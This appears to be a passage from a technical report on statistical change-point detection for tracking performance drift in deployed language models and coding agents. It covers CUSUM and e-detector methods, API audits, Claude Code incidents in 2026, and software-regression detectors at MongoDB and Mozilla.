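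For this case, Yu and colleagues prove that the delay is at most of order σ² log(Δ/α)/κ², where Δ is the number of batches before the change, provided that Δκ²/σ² exceeds a large enough multiple of log(Δ/α). This condition restricts only the history before the change, so the new level has to last only as long as the delay.

When few batches precede a change, waiting for more data can't make up for the short history, because the contrast can never exceed κ√Δ while the threshold keeps rising. Yu and colleagues note that the chance of detection is highest soon after the change and then declines. Suppose the score shifts by σ after only ten batches. Without noise, the contrast is above the default threshold from day 34 to day 78 and below it on every later day. A team that hasn't detected the change by day 78 will probably never detect it with this rule.

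Applying the rule every day, instead of once at the end of the year, can catch a temporary drop before the recovery hides it. With the 1/t² budget, the 14-day drop from the earlier example reaches the threshold on its last day if it is at least 4.6 points. Two weeks after the recovery, the drop would have to be at least 6.8 points. In the year-end scan it would have to be at least 12.4 points, even though that scan uses the much lower default threshold.

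### Old changes in a growing record

A growing record eventually violates the theorem's spacing condition. If updates come every 30 batches, the required spacing, T^(3/4), exceeds 30 once T passes about 93, again with the constants set to one. With the corrected exponent of 6/7, the limit is about 53 batches. The real constants are unknown, so the condition could fail earlier or later.

The team may also see past changes disappear. Suppose the agent passes 58% of its 350 daily tasks for 30 days, 53% for the next 30, and 58% from then on. Without noise, the full scan with the 1/t² budget first reports the fall on day 42 and keeps reporting it until day 70. From day 71, the recovery has reduced the contrast so much that the scan finds no change, although the bad month is still in the record. Both changes reappear only around day 273, when enough normal days have followed the recovery for it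 to cross the threshold. Estimated dates can also move as new data arrive. A dashboard that shows only the latest segmentation would drop or redate earlier alarms, so a team should store each alarm with the data available at the time.

Restarting after each confirmed change fixes this problem. The team begins a new stretch and ignores the earlier batches, so old changes no longer affect the scan. Yu and colleagues restart with the first batch after the alarm. They prove that if the changes are large enough relative to their spacing, the delay is always less than a quarter of the shortest spacing, so at least three quarters of each flat stretch remains available for detecting the next change. The required spacing is then of order σ² log(Δ/α)/κ², rather than a power of T.

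In the threshold 4σ√log(t/α), t starts at the beginning of the whole stream, so the threshold keeps rising through every restart. If changes come every Δ batches, no contrast can exceed about κ√(Δ/2), and the threshold eventually passes that value. The same happens with the 1/t² budget. For five-point changes every 30 days, the threshold becomes too high to detect them after a little over five years. The team can avoid this by resetting t at each restart, but then every new stretch has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

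Restarting from the estimated change date would keep more data, but the scores since that date helped cause the alarm, so they are no longer a fair sample. If the batches after the alarm are independent of earlier ones, the false alarm guarantee applies to them exactly as it did at the beginning.

The drawback of restarting is that each decision affects later ones. If a false alarm leads to a restart five days before a real five-point fall, the new stretch has only five normal days. Its contrast can't exceed 5 × √5, or 11.2 points, and the threshold is higher than that on every day when the contrast comes close to it. The monitor will therefore probably miss a fall that it would have found in under two weeks with the old data. A team should therefore confirm a change before restarting.

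A fixed window is a simpler alternative. Yu and colleagues scan only the last w batches and set the threshold at σ√(2 log(2w²/α)), which keeps the chance of a false alarm in any period of w batches below α. For a 90-day window and α = 5%, the threshold is 5.0σ. Old changes leave the window automatically, but the team has to choose the window's length, and detecting a small change may require more data than the window holds.

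### Procedures built for streams

All of these repairs adapt an offline scan. Other procedures update a running total when a batch arrives and need no scan.

Page's CUSUM rule is the classic example. The team specifies the normal score μ and the fall κ it wants to detect, then computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1}) + (κ/σ²)(μ − κ/2 − X_t),

raising an alarm when S_t reaches log A. The average run length is then at least A. For μ = 58 and κ = 5, the total rises when a day's score is below 55.5 and falls when it is above. At a true pass rate of 53%, it rises by 1.8 a day on average. Since log 1,000 is 6.9, an alarm comes after about four days, with an average run length of at least 1,000 days.

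No other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay, provided the distributions before and after the change are exactly as specified. The delay is about log A divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or 2σ² log A/κ² for a Gaussian shift. This has the same form as the earlier estimate for the newest change, with A in place of T.

The rule can fail when its specification is wrong. If the real fall is only two points, the total drifts back towards zero, so an alarm may take a very long time. Designing for a two-point fall instead makes the rule sensitive to errors in μ. A 28-day average estimates μ with a standard error of 0.5 points, and if the estimate is more than one point too high, the total will drift upwards even though the agent hasn't changed.

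Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, doesn't require a normal level. It keeps a window of n recent outcomes between 0 and 1. If any split of the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁ satisfies

√(n₀n₁/n) × |difference in means| > √(log(4n/δ_A)/2),

it discards the older data. The left side is the CUSUM contrast again, so ADWIN is close to the first scan of binary segmentation with automatic restarts. Its guarantee applies to each check separately: if the mean has not changed within the window, the chance of a false cut is at most δ_A. With δ_A = 0.2% and one check a day, the bounds for a year add up to 73%, and the average run length is at least about 250 days.

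The limit assumes outcomes that can vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, so if the team enters daily averages, the limit is more than 200 points and the method will almost never detect anything. If the team enters individual passes and failures and allows cuts only between days, the limit is equivalent to about 6.3σ after a year. Moen and colleagues note that the Python library River includes ADWIN mainly to indicate when to retrain a model, and has no tools for calibrating false alarms.

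E-detectors keep the form of Page's rule but need much weaker assumptions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define one as a nonnegative running statistic. If nothing has changed, its expected value when the team stops must be at most the expected number of batches run by then, whatever stopping rule the team uses. So if the team stops when the statistic reaches A, the expected number of batches until a false alarm is at least A.

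For an agent that runs m tasks a day, let F_t be the share that fail and f₀ the highest failure rate the team will tolerate. A suitable statistic starts at V₀ = 0 and follows

V_t = exp(λ(F_t − f₀) − λ²/(8m)) × (1 + V_{t−1}).

The exponential has an expected value of at most 1 when the tasks are independent and their average failure probability is at most f₀. V_t therefore grows by at most 1 a day on average, and takes at least 1,000 days on average to reach 1,000. The chance that it reaches 1,000 within d days is at most d/1,000. These bounds hold even if the tasks differ in difficulty and the failure rate varies below f₀.

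The constant λ sets how strongly the statistic reacts. If the failure rate rises from 42% to 47% and f₀ is 42%, the best choice is λ = 4 × 350 × 0.05 = 70, and the logarithm of V_t then grows by 1.75 a day. The delay is about four days, as with Page's rule. If the team tolerates a failure rate of up to 44%, the margin shrinks from five points to three and the delay rises to 11 days. A team that doesn't know how large a change to expect can average several statistics with different values of λ. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the average is still an e-detector.

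Cao uses the factor 1 + λ(L − f₀) for single outcomes, where L is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ is below 1/f₀. This also takes about four days when applied to each task separately, but about 61 when applied to the daily failure share, because the limit on λ prevents it from using how little an average of 350 tasks varies. Processing tasks separately requires each task's chance of failure, given the earlier results, to be at most f₀, which is false for the hard tasks on a fixed list. The exponential form avoids both problems.

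Ordinary e-detectors need the normal range in advance. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove this requirement in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. For each possible constant level, they add up the evidence against it from every starting date. They raise an alarm only when the total is at least A for every level, which means that no single constant score explains the whole record well. The average run length is at least A, and if the change comes late enough, the delay is again 2σ² log A/κ² to leading order. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, they give starting date s a weight proportional to 1/(s log²(es)), which lengthens the delay by order log T × σ²/κ² for a change after batch T.

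Conformal martingales need even less information about the scores. The analyst ranks each new score among all the scores so far. If the order of the scores carries no information, the ranks are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever distribution the scores come from. The analyst makes a sequence of imaginary bets that the ranks are not uniform, and a large gain is evidence of a change.

The older version starts betting on the first day and tends to lose money while nothing changes, so it has to recover those losses after a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which a change after T observations takes at least about 0.09T more observations to detect. In September 2026 they proposed starting a new bet at every date and adding up the gains. If the weights on the starting dates add up to at most 1, raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising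 a false alarm below α. If every weight is 1, raising an alarm when the total reaches A gives an average run length of at least A and at most a d/A chance of a false alarm within d days.

They prove that the delay is about log T or log A, respectively, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that no valid method can do better to leading order when changes come late. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the median delay for the latest changes by a factor of about 350. The simulations used a fixed betting function, not the self-tuning version in the optimality theorem. The procedure was also very cautious, raising an alarm within 2,000 observations on one of 1,000 flat streams when the permitted false alarm rate was 10%.

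A short history before the change again limits detection. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if a change comes after a fixed number of observations, no method that controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm for all distributions can guarantee detecting every possible change. Apart from those first few observations, the stream looks the same as one that had the new distribution from the start. Correlated batches also complicate the conformal method, because a run of bad server days makes the order of the scores informative even when the agent hasn't changed.

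The table compares the methods for a five-point fall after 100 normal days, with 350 tasks a day and a well-chosen setting for each method. The delays are approximate, and the methods have different guarantees, so a shorter delay does not by itself make a method better.

| Procedure | False-alarm guarantee | Delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM contrast with 1/t² budget | at most 5% chance of ever raising one | 12 days | independent noise, known σ |
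| Page's CUSUM rule | average run length of at least 1,000 days | 4 days | known distributions before and after |
| ADWIN, δ_A = 0.2% | at most 0.2% chance at each daily check | 12 days | independent outcomes between 0 and 1 |
| E-detector, f₀ = 42% | average run length of at least 1,000 days, and at most d/1,000 chance within d days | 4 days | failure rate at most f₀ before the change, independent tasks |
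| Restarted conformal martingale, A = 1,000 | same as for the e-detector | 4 days in theory, after a very long history | independent batches with one unknown distribution before the change |

These delays are for a team that grades a batch every day. Grading a deployment log may need paid reviewers, and if the team grades one interaction in 100, up to 99 can pass after a change before it has any evidence. Cao proves that when grading is scarce, this wait adds to the time needed to collect evidence, so if the team grades a share b of interactions, the worst-case delay grows by about 1/b interactions. The team can shorten the wait by watching the inputs, which costs nothing and can show when to grade more.

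A change in the inputs alone shouldn't trigger the alarm. In Cao's study of an income prediction model trained on Californian data, the inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

### A rule for daily batches

A team that doesn't want to specify a normal level or the size of a change can use the CUSUM contrast with a better spending schedule and restarts.

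1. Run the same tasks with the same grader at the same time each day. Estimate σ from a period without known changes, using the long-run variance if neighbouring days are correlated.
2. Let t be the number of batches since the current stretch began. Raise no alarms while t is 10 or less.
3. From t = 11, compute the CUSUM contrast at every split of the current stretch. Raise an alarm if the largest exceeds σ√(2 log(4t(t − 1)²)).
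4. After an alarm, save the best split as the estimated date. Look for confirmation in the release record, in separate runs of an old version, and by passing stored outputs through the old and new graders.
5. If the change is real, begin a new stretch with the first batch after the alarm and reset t to 1. Otherwise, keep the current stretch and continue.

Step 3 allows a false-alarm probability of 0.05 × 10/(t(t − 1)) on day t, which adds up to 5% over all days from day 11 onwards. With independent Gaussian noise and a correct σ, the rule therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm in a stretch without changes. Each restart allows another 5%, so a team with 12 restarts should allow for up to 0.65 false alarms on average over its 13 stretches. The 5% limit holds for each new stretch only if step 4 doesn't use that stretch's own scores.

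For the agent with 350 tasks a day and 100 normal days of history, the rule detects a five-point fall after about ten days, a three-point fall after about 33, and a two-point fall after nearly six months. A one-point fall reaches the threshold only if noise adds to its contrast, which 100 days of history limit to ten points. If the team cares about a loss that small or is worried about slow drift, it can run the e-detector alongside this rule, with f₀ set to the highest failure rate it will accept and kept there when a new stretch begins.

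## What monitoring of deployed language models has found

Outside researchers check commercial language models for unannounced changes, and Anthropic has published dated accounts of faults in its own products. These records give a rough idea of how often deployed systems change and how long the changes last. That frequency and duration largely determine whether a change point method has enough data to find the changes.

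### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. In each check, the researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token of output (a word or part of a word). They recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the leading candidates for that token, rather than grading answers.

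A language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. These numbers contain much more information than the token itself. They also fluctuate when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers needed a statistical test. To compare two periods, they averaged each token's log probability within each period and computed

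S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

A permutation test then shows whether S is unusually large. The analyst pools the responses from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, using fine-tuning, random noise and pruning (setting some of the weights to zero). They compared their test with two others, one based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and one based on the wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. The table shows each method's AUC, here the chance that an altered model gets a higher statistic than an unaltered one, and the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

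| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for log probabilities and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the advantage of log probabilities is mainly their lower cost. However, they were much better at detecting pruning. They reached an AUC of 0.9 when 0.1% of the weights were missing, while the algebra questions reached it at about 6% and the wording test at 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation and changes the weights far less.

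If a monitor ran the permutation test every hour at the 5% level, an unchanged endpoint would trigger about 438 false alarms a year, so the researchers used a stricter rule in the field. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which they computed from 100 hourly values. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

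Twelve standard deviations is a very high limit, since about five would have been enough for all the hourly comparisons in the study if the noise were independent and Gaussian. But neighbouring comparisons share most of their data, and 100 consecutive values of S draw on only about six days of responses. A standard deviation estimated from one quiet week can easily be too low, so a large safety margin makes sense.

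For a single token, this comparison is the CUSUM contrast on a 48-hour interval split in the middle, up to a constant factor. Like any fixed window, it limits the data available for detecting a small shift, and here the limit is one day on each side. The researchers suggest Page's CUSUM charts as a possible improvement.

### About one suspected change a year

The hourly checks flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The endpoints joined and left the study at different times, and their records total 42.8 years, so the average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years of combined records, where the average rate would have produced about six. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

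If a system changes about once a year, hourly data usually satisfy the spacing condition for plain binary segmentation. With constants set to one, the minimum spacing of T^(3/4) is about 906 hours, or 38 days, for a year of hourly checks. The corrected exponent of 6/7 raises it to about 100 days. One change a year still meets this minimum unless it falls near either end of the record.

Some suspected changes were closer together than average, however. One model on the provider Nebius had three between August and October 2025. Three changes divide a record into four flat stretches, so in 92 days the shortest can last at most 23 days. For a record of that length, T^(3/4) is about 13 days and T^(6/7) is about 30. The condition could therefore hold with the published exponent but not with the corrected one.

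*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can't give a false alarm rate because nobody confirmed which changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier detections. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The rate of 0.86 also excludes any change too small to pass the strict limit.

A real change in log probabilities may not matter to users. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. A customer could respond to an alarm by running a proper evaluation, but the alarm alone isn't evidence that the model has become worse.

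### Detecting changes from the output alone

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by a team that included some of the same researchers, presents B3IT, a method that avoids this limitation because it needs only the first token of the output.

At temperature zero, a model should always produce its most likely token. If one token is well ahead, a small change to the weights doesn't affect the output. If two tokens are tied, the output varies between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make the output constant. The team proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change tends to zero for ordinary prompts, but when there is a tie, it tends to infinity for almost every direction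 in which the weights could move.

Limited numerical precision makes exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never occur. The team finds them by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This method worked on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after 1,000 prompts per endpoint. The monitor then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later compares them with three new answers per prompt.

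Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. If two tokens are exactly tied and nothing has changed, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time. But the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. On altered models, B3IT had an AUC of about 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only output cost $67 a year and had an AUC of 0.88.

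The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but with only eight changes the true rate could plausibly be from one to five. The provider Together AI confirmed one of the changes in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. Another entry there may explain two more.

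A change counted as persistent only if it followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four days. This rule is a sensible protection against false alarms, but it excludes short incidents. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice about one such incident. A faulty update to the software that runs its models lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours before the company rolled it back. A daily check would have run only two or three times in that period.

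Both API audits also bypass the software that customers use around a model. They can detect that a provider has replaced the model behind an endpoint, but they would have missed all three product changes that Anthropic traced in its coding agent in spring 2026, because those changes did not affect the API.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's three product changes were a lower reasoning effort (March 4 to April 7), a caching bug (March 26 to April 10) and an instruction to keep answers short (April 16 to April 20). In order, the six start and end dates are 22, 12, 3, 6 and 4 days apart. For a 90-day record, T^(3/4) is about 29 days, so every gap is too short for the theorem to apply, even with the published exponent.

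The company's evaluations missed these problems for different reasons. For reasoning effort, internal tests did show "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, with much shorter waiting times, and Anthropic judged this an acceptable trade. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old default. Better statistics would not have helped, because the disagreement was over how large a loss of intelligence matters.

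The caching bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the product displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The bug also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Monitoring token use in real sessions might therefore have revealed a problem that a pass rate on fresh tasks could not.

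Anthropic tested the prompt instruction internally for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. It found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. Picking out the one evaluation that shows a drop tends to exaggerate the size of the drop, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

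The table shows how large a drop must be for binary segmentation to have about an even chance of detecting it with the default threshold. The figures apply when the incident is the only change in a 60-day record and the analyst checks on the incident's last day, before data from the recovery make the drop harder to detect.

| Incident | Length | Drop needed at 50 tasks a day | Drop needed at 350 tasks a day |
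|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update, August 2025 | 2 daily batches | 14.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Prompt instruction | 4 days | 10.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Caching bug | 15 days | 6.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 days | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |

A three-point drop in the last four days contributes

3 × √(56 × 4/60) = 5.8 points

to the contrast. The default threshold for 60 days is 2.86σ, so σ must be at most 2.03 points, which takes about 600 tasks a day. A 90% chance of detection takes about 1,240. These figures are for a single look. If the team looks every day and uses the rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, it needs about 2,000 tasks a day.

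Reusing the same tasks could cut the 600 tasks to about 150 and the 2,000 to about 500 if differences in difficulty account for three quarters of the variance, as they did for one coding agent. Even then, the team would confirm the drop only on the day before Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

### One bad spell or six changes

Overlapping incidents are harder to separate than they look in the table. Suppose a team ran 350 tasks a day for the 90 days from February 8 to May 8, and each of the three product changes lowered the expected score by three points while it was active. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the first two changes, so this is only an illustration.

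If the test tasks never sit idle long enough to trigger the caching bug, the team's scores fall on March 4, recover on April 7, and dip again from April 16 to 20. Without noise, the largest contrast in the first scan is 7.2 points, at March 4. This is below the threshold of 7.9 points, so binary segmentation detects no shift. A search of shorter intervals does better because the March 4 fall has a contrast of 11.3 points within the days from February 8 to April 6.

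If the team adds idle sessions so that the bug affects every task, the first scan finds a contrast of 10.1 points and the method cuts at March 4. The next scan cuts at April 10, where the contrast is 14.4 points, and no later contrast exceeds the threshold. The method therefore reports one 37-day period of degraded performance. That is a fair summary of what users experienced, but it would probably lead engineers to look for a single cause that began on March 4 and ended on April 10. It also misses the change on March 26 and the last incident. With 50 tasks a day, the threshold is 20.9 points and the method finds nothing in either case.

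Anthropic describes a similar difficulty with changes that each affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule. Their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

A developer knows when it plans to change the product, so comparing the old and new versions side by side before release is a better option than searching for these dates. For a 90% chance of detecting a three-point drop at the usual 5% significance level, this takes about 5,700 task runs per version, or about 1,400 on a fixed list of tasks with the same spread of difficulty as before.

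Anthropic's planned remedies follow this approach. The company said that for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model and continue testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence. Waiting periods would also help an outside monitor by spacing changes further apart.

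Usage logs are another source of evidence, but changes in logging can look like changes in behaviour. A public analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions found that the median length of the agent's thinking fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March. Claude Code team member bcherny replied that a setting introduced in February hid thinking from the display but did not affect the thinking itself. If a log omits the hidden text, the measured length of thinking can fall even when the agent thinks as much as before.

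Hiding text on a screen would not explain why the number of files the agent read before making an edit also fell, from 6.6 to 2.0. The lower default effort from March 4 might explain it. A change point in thinking length alone could therefore reflect the logging change, the product change or both, and the team would need the exact date of each to tell them apart.

### A public tracker with 50 tasks a day

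Marginlab, an independent project, runs Claude Code on 50 software tasks once a day and publishes the pass rate, producing the kind of series that binary segmentation can be applied to. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tasks are a curated subset of SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. Marginlab uses the ordinary command-line product instead of its own test software, so its scores should reflect changes to the product as well as to the model. It also publishes token counts, cost, running time and the number of tool calls.

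In late January 2026, the tracker reported a statistically significant fall from a baseline of 58% to 54% over the past month. A month of daily runs gives about 1,500 results, so the monthly average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the baseline is exact, the fall is 3.1 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. If the baseline is also a one-month average, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the fall is only 2.2 standard errors.

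Those figures apply to one comparison chosen in advance, but Marginlab compares daily, weekly and monthly averages with the baseline and reports any difference significant at the 5% level. If the agent never changes, the daily comparisons alone should produce about 18 false alarms a year, and twelve separate monthly comparisons have about a 46% chance of producing at least one.

Binary segmentation would probably have missed the fall. With 30 days on each side, a four-point fall contributes 15.5 points to the contrast, while the default threshold for 60 days is 20.0 points. Reaching the threshold would take about 58 days on each side, or a fall of 5.2 points with 30 days on each side.

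This result depends heavily on σ, which the calculation sets at its upper limit of 7 points. If the tasks are the same every day and difficulty again accounts for three quarters of the variance, σ is 3.5 points and the threshold is about 10. The four-point fall would then be clearly detectable. Measuring σ on an unchanged version would therefore help Marginlab more than changing the segmentation method.

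Anthropic acknowledged a fault in the software around the model at about that time, which it introduced on January 26 and rolled back on January 28. However, two bad days can't easily explain a four-point fall in a monthly average. Even if the agent had failed every task on both days, the average would have fallen by only 3.9 points. Either something else lowered the score, or much of the fall was chance.

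### Evidence from software performance tests

Neither the API audits nor Marginlab's tracker used binary segmentation. No published study appears to have run it on repeated evaluation scores from a language model and compared its output with known dates of change, so there is essentially no direct evidence of how well it works on such data. The closest industrial precedent is software performance testing, in which companies time the same tests on successive versions of a program and look for slowdowns.

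*The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Ingo and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for detecting changes in software performance at MongoDB, a database company. Engineers had previously looked for changes by inspecting graphs. The new system uses the E-Divisive means algorithm, and a person reviews the changes it finds before anyone investigates further. Daly and colleagues report a dramatic fall in false positives and that the system helped them catch smaller regressions.

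Like binary segmentation, E-Divisive splits the data recursively, but it uses the distances between observations to compare whole distributions instead of means. It traditionally uses random permutations to decide when to stop, so two runs on the same data can give different results.

It can also miss short-lived changes. *Hunter* (2023), a paper on a tool that builds on the same algorithm, describes a known problem with regressions that developers quickly revert. In one of its examples from MongoDB's public data, the tool finds a change only because it searches windows of a fixed size, which is the remedy that the earlier examples of short dips would suggest.

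E-Divisive may also stop early on a given day and return only some of the changes. MongoDB's system reduces this problem by storing every change it has flagged. According to *Hunter*, the stored list prevents a change from disappearing while a developer is still working on it. It also keeps a false alarm muted once someone has rejected it.

Reported false alarm rates vary widely. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026) cite false positive rates as high as 99% for MongoDB's original system. They also examined a year of alerts at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Engineers had confirmed 56.3% of the 3,912 alert groups and rejected 12.5%, while 31.2% were still unresolved, so about 18% of the resolved groups were false. In 6.8% of all groups, an engineer had manually added at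 least one alert that the system had missed.

One false alert at Mozilla took an engineer about four working days to investigate. An AI team might lose a similar amount of time to a false alert.

Mozilla's detector is simpler than binary segmentation. It uses Student's t-test to compare the 12 measurements from a new version onwards with the previous 12 to 24, and raises an alert only if the t-value is above 7 and the change is larger than 2%. With 12 measurements on each side, a t-value of 7 requires a jump of about 2.9σ. For the coding agent, that would be 7.5 points at 350 tasks a day and 20 points at 50 tasks a day, so a detector with Mozilla's settings would miss most realistic regressions. The 2% threshold is still useful because it filters out changes too small to matter.

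To test alternatives, Besbes and colleagues asked eleven Mozilla engineers to mark changes in 174 series, then ran 25 methods, including plain and wild binary segmentation. Mozilla's own method was very cautious. Of the changes it reported, 99.2% matched a mark by at least one engineer, but it found only 57.7% of the marked changes. Methods that analyse the whole series, including binary segmentation, generally found more of the changes but reported many more false ones. Letting several methods vote raised the F1-score, which combines both kinds of error, by 11%.

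The engineers' marks are an imperfect standard. A detection counted as correct if it was within five measurements of any engineer's mark, but 22% of the marks had no support from any other engineer who saw the same series, and only 24% had support from all of them. A method can therefore score well by agreeing with one particularly sensitive engineer.

Human judgement was more consistent in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen people with experience in performance engineering marked changes in series from MongoDB, Oracle's GraalVM and the database SAP HANA. Agreement between one person and the others averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical marks. People marked an average of 1.1 to 3.2 changes per series, depending on the system.

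Costa and colleagues also tested twelve change point methods and found that results depended strongly on which system the data came from. Choosing the best settings improved the F1-score by 28% on average, but this requires records in which someone has already marked the changes, and few AI teams have these for their agents. A team could create a small set by switching between two known versions of an agent on dates it chooses, which would also avoid relying on human judgement.

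Performance tests and evaluation scores also differ in their noise. The MongoDB and SAP HANA series contained more extreme values than series from fields such as finance and weather. A test can run much slower than usual when other programs compete for the machine, but there is a limit to how fast it can run. A pass rate can't have outliers that large. But performance engineers can usually repeat a test many times, while each run of a coding agent on a long task may be expensive.

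Mozilla's system doesn't test every code change at first, so a slowdown may have several possible causes. When the detector finds a slowdown, the system tests the skipped versions several times each to find which change caused it. An AI developer that keeps old versions of a model can also retest them to date a change in behaviour, instead of relying on the original noisy scores. A customer who reaches the model only through an API usually can't, because the provider may no longer serve the old version.
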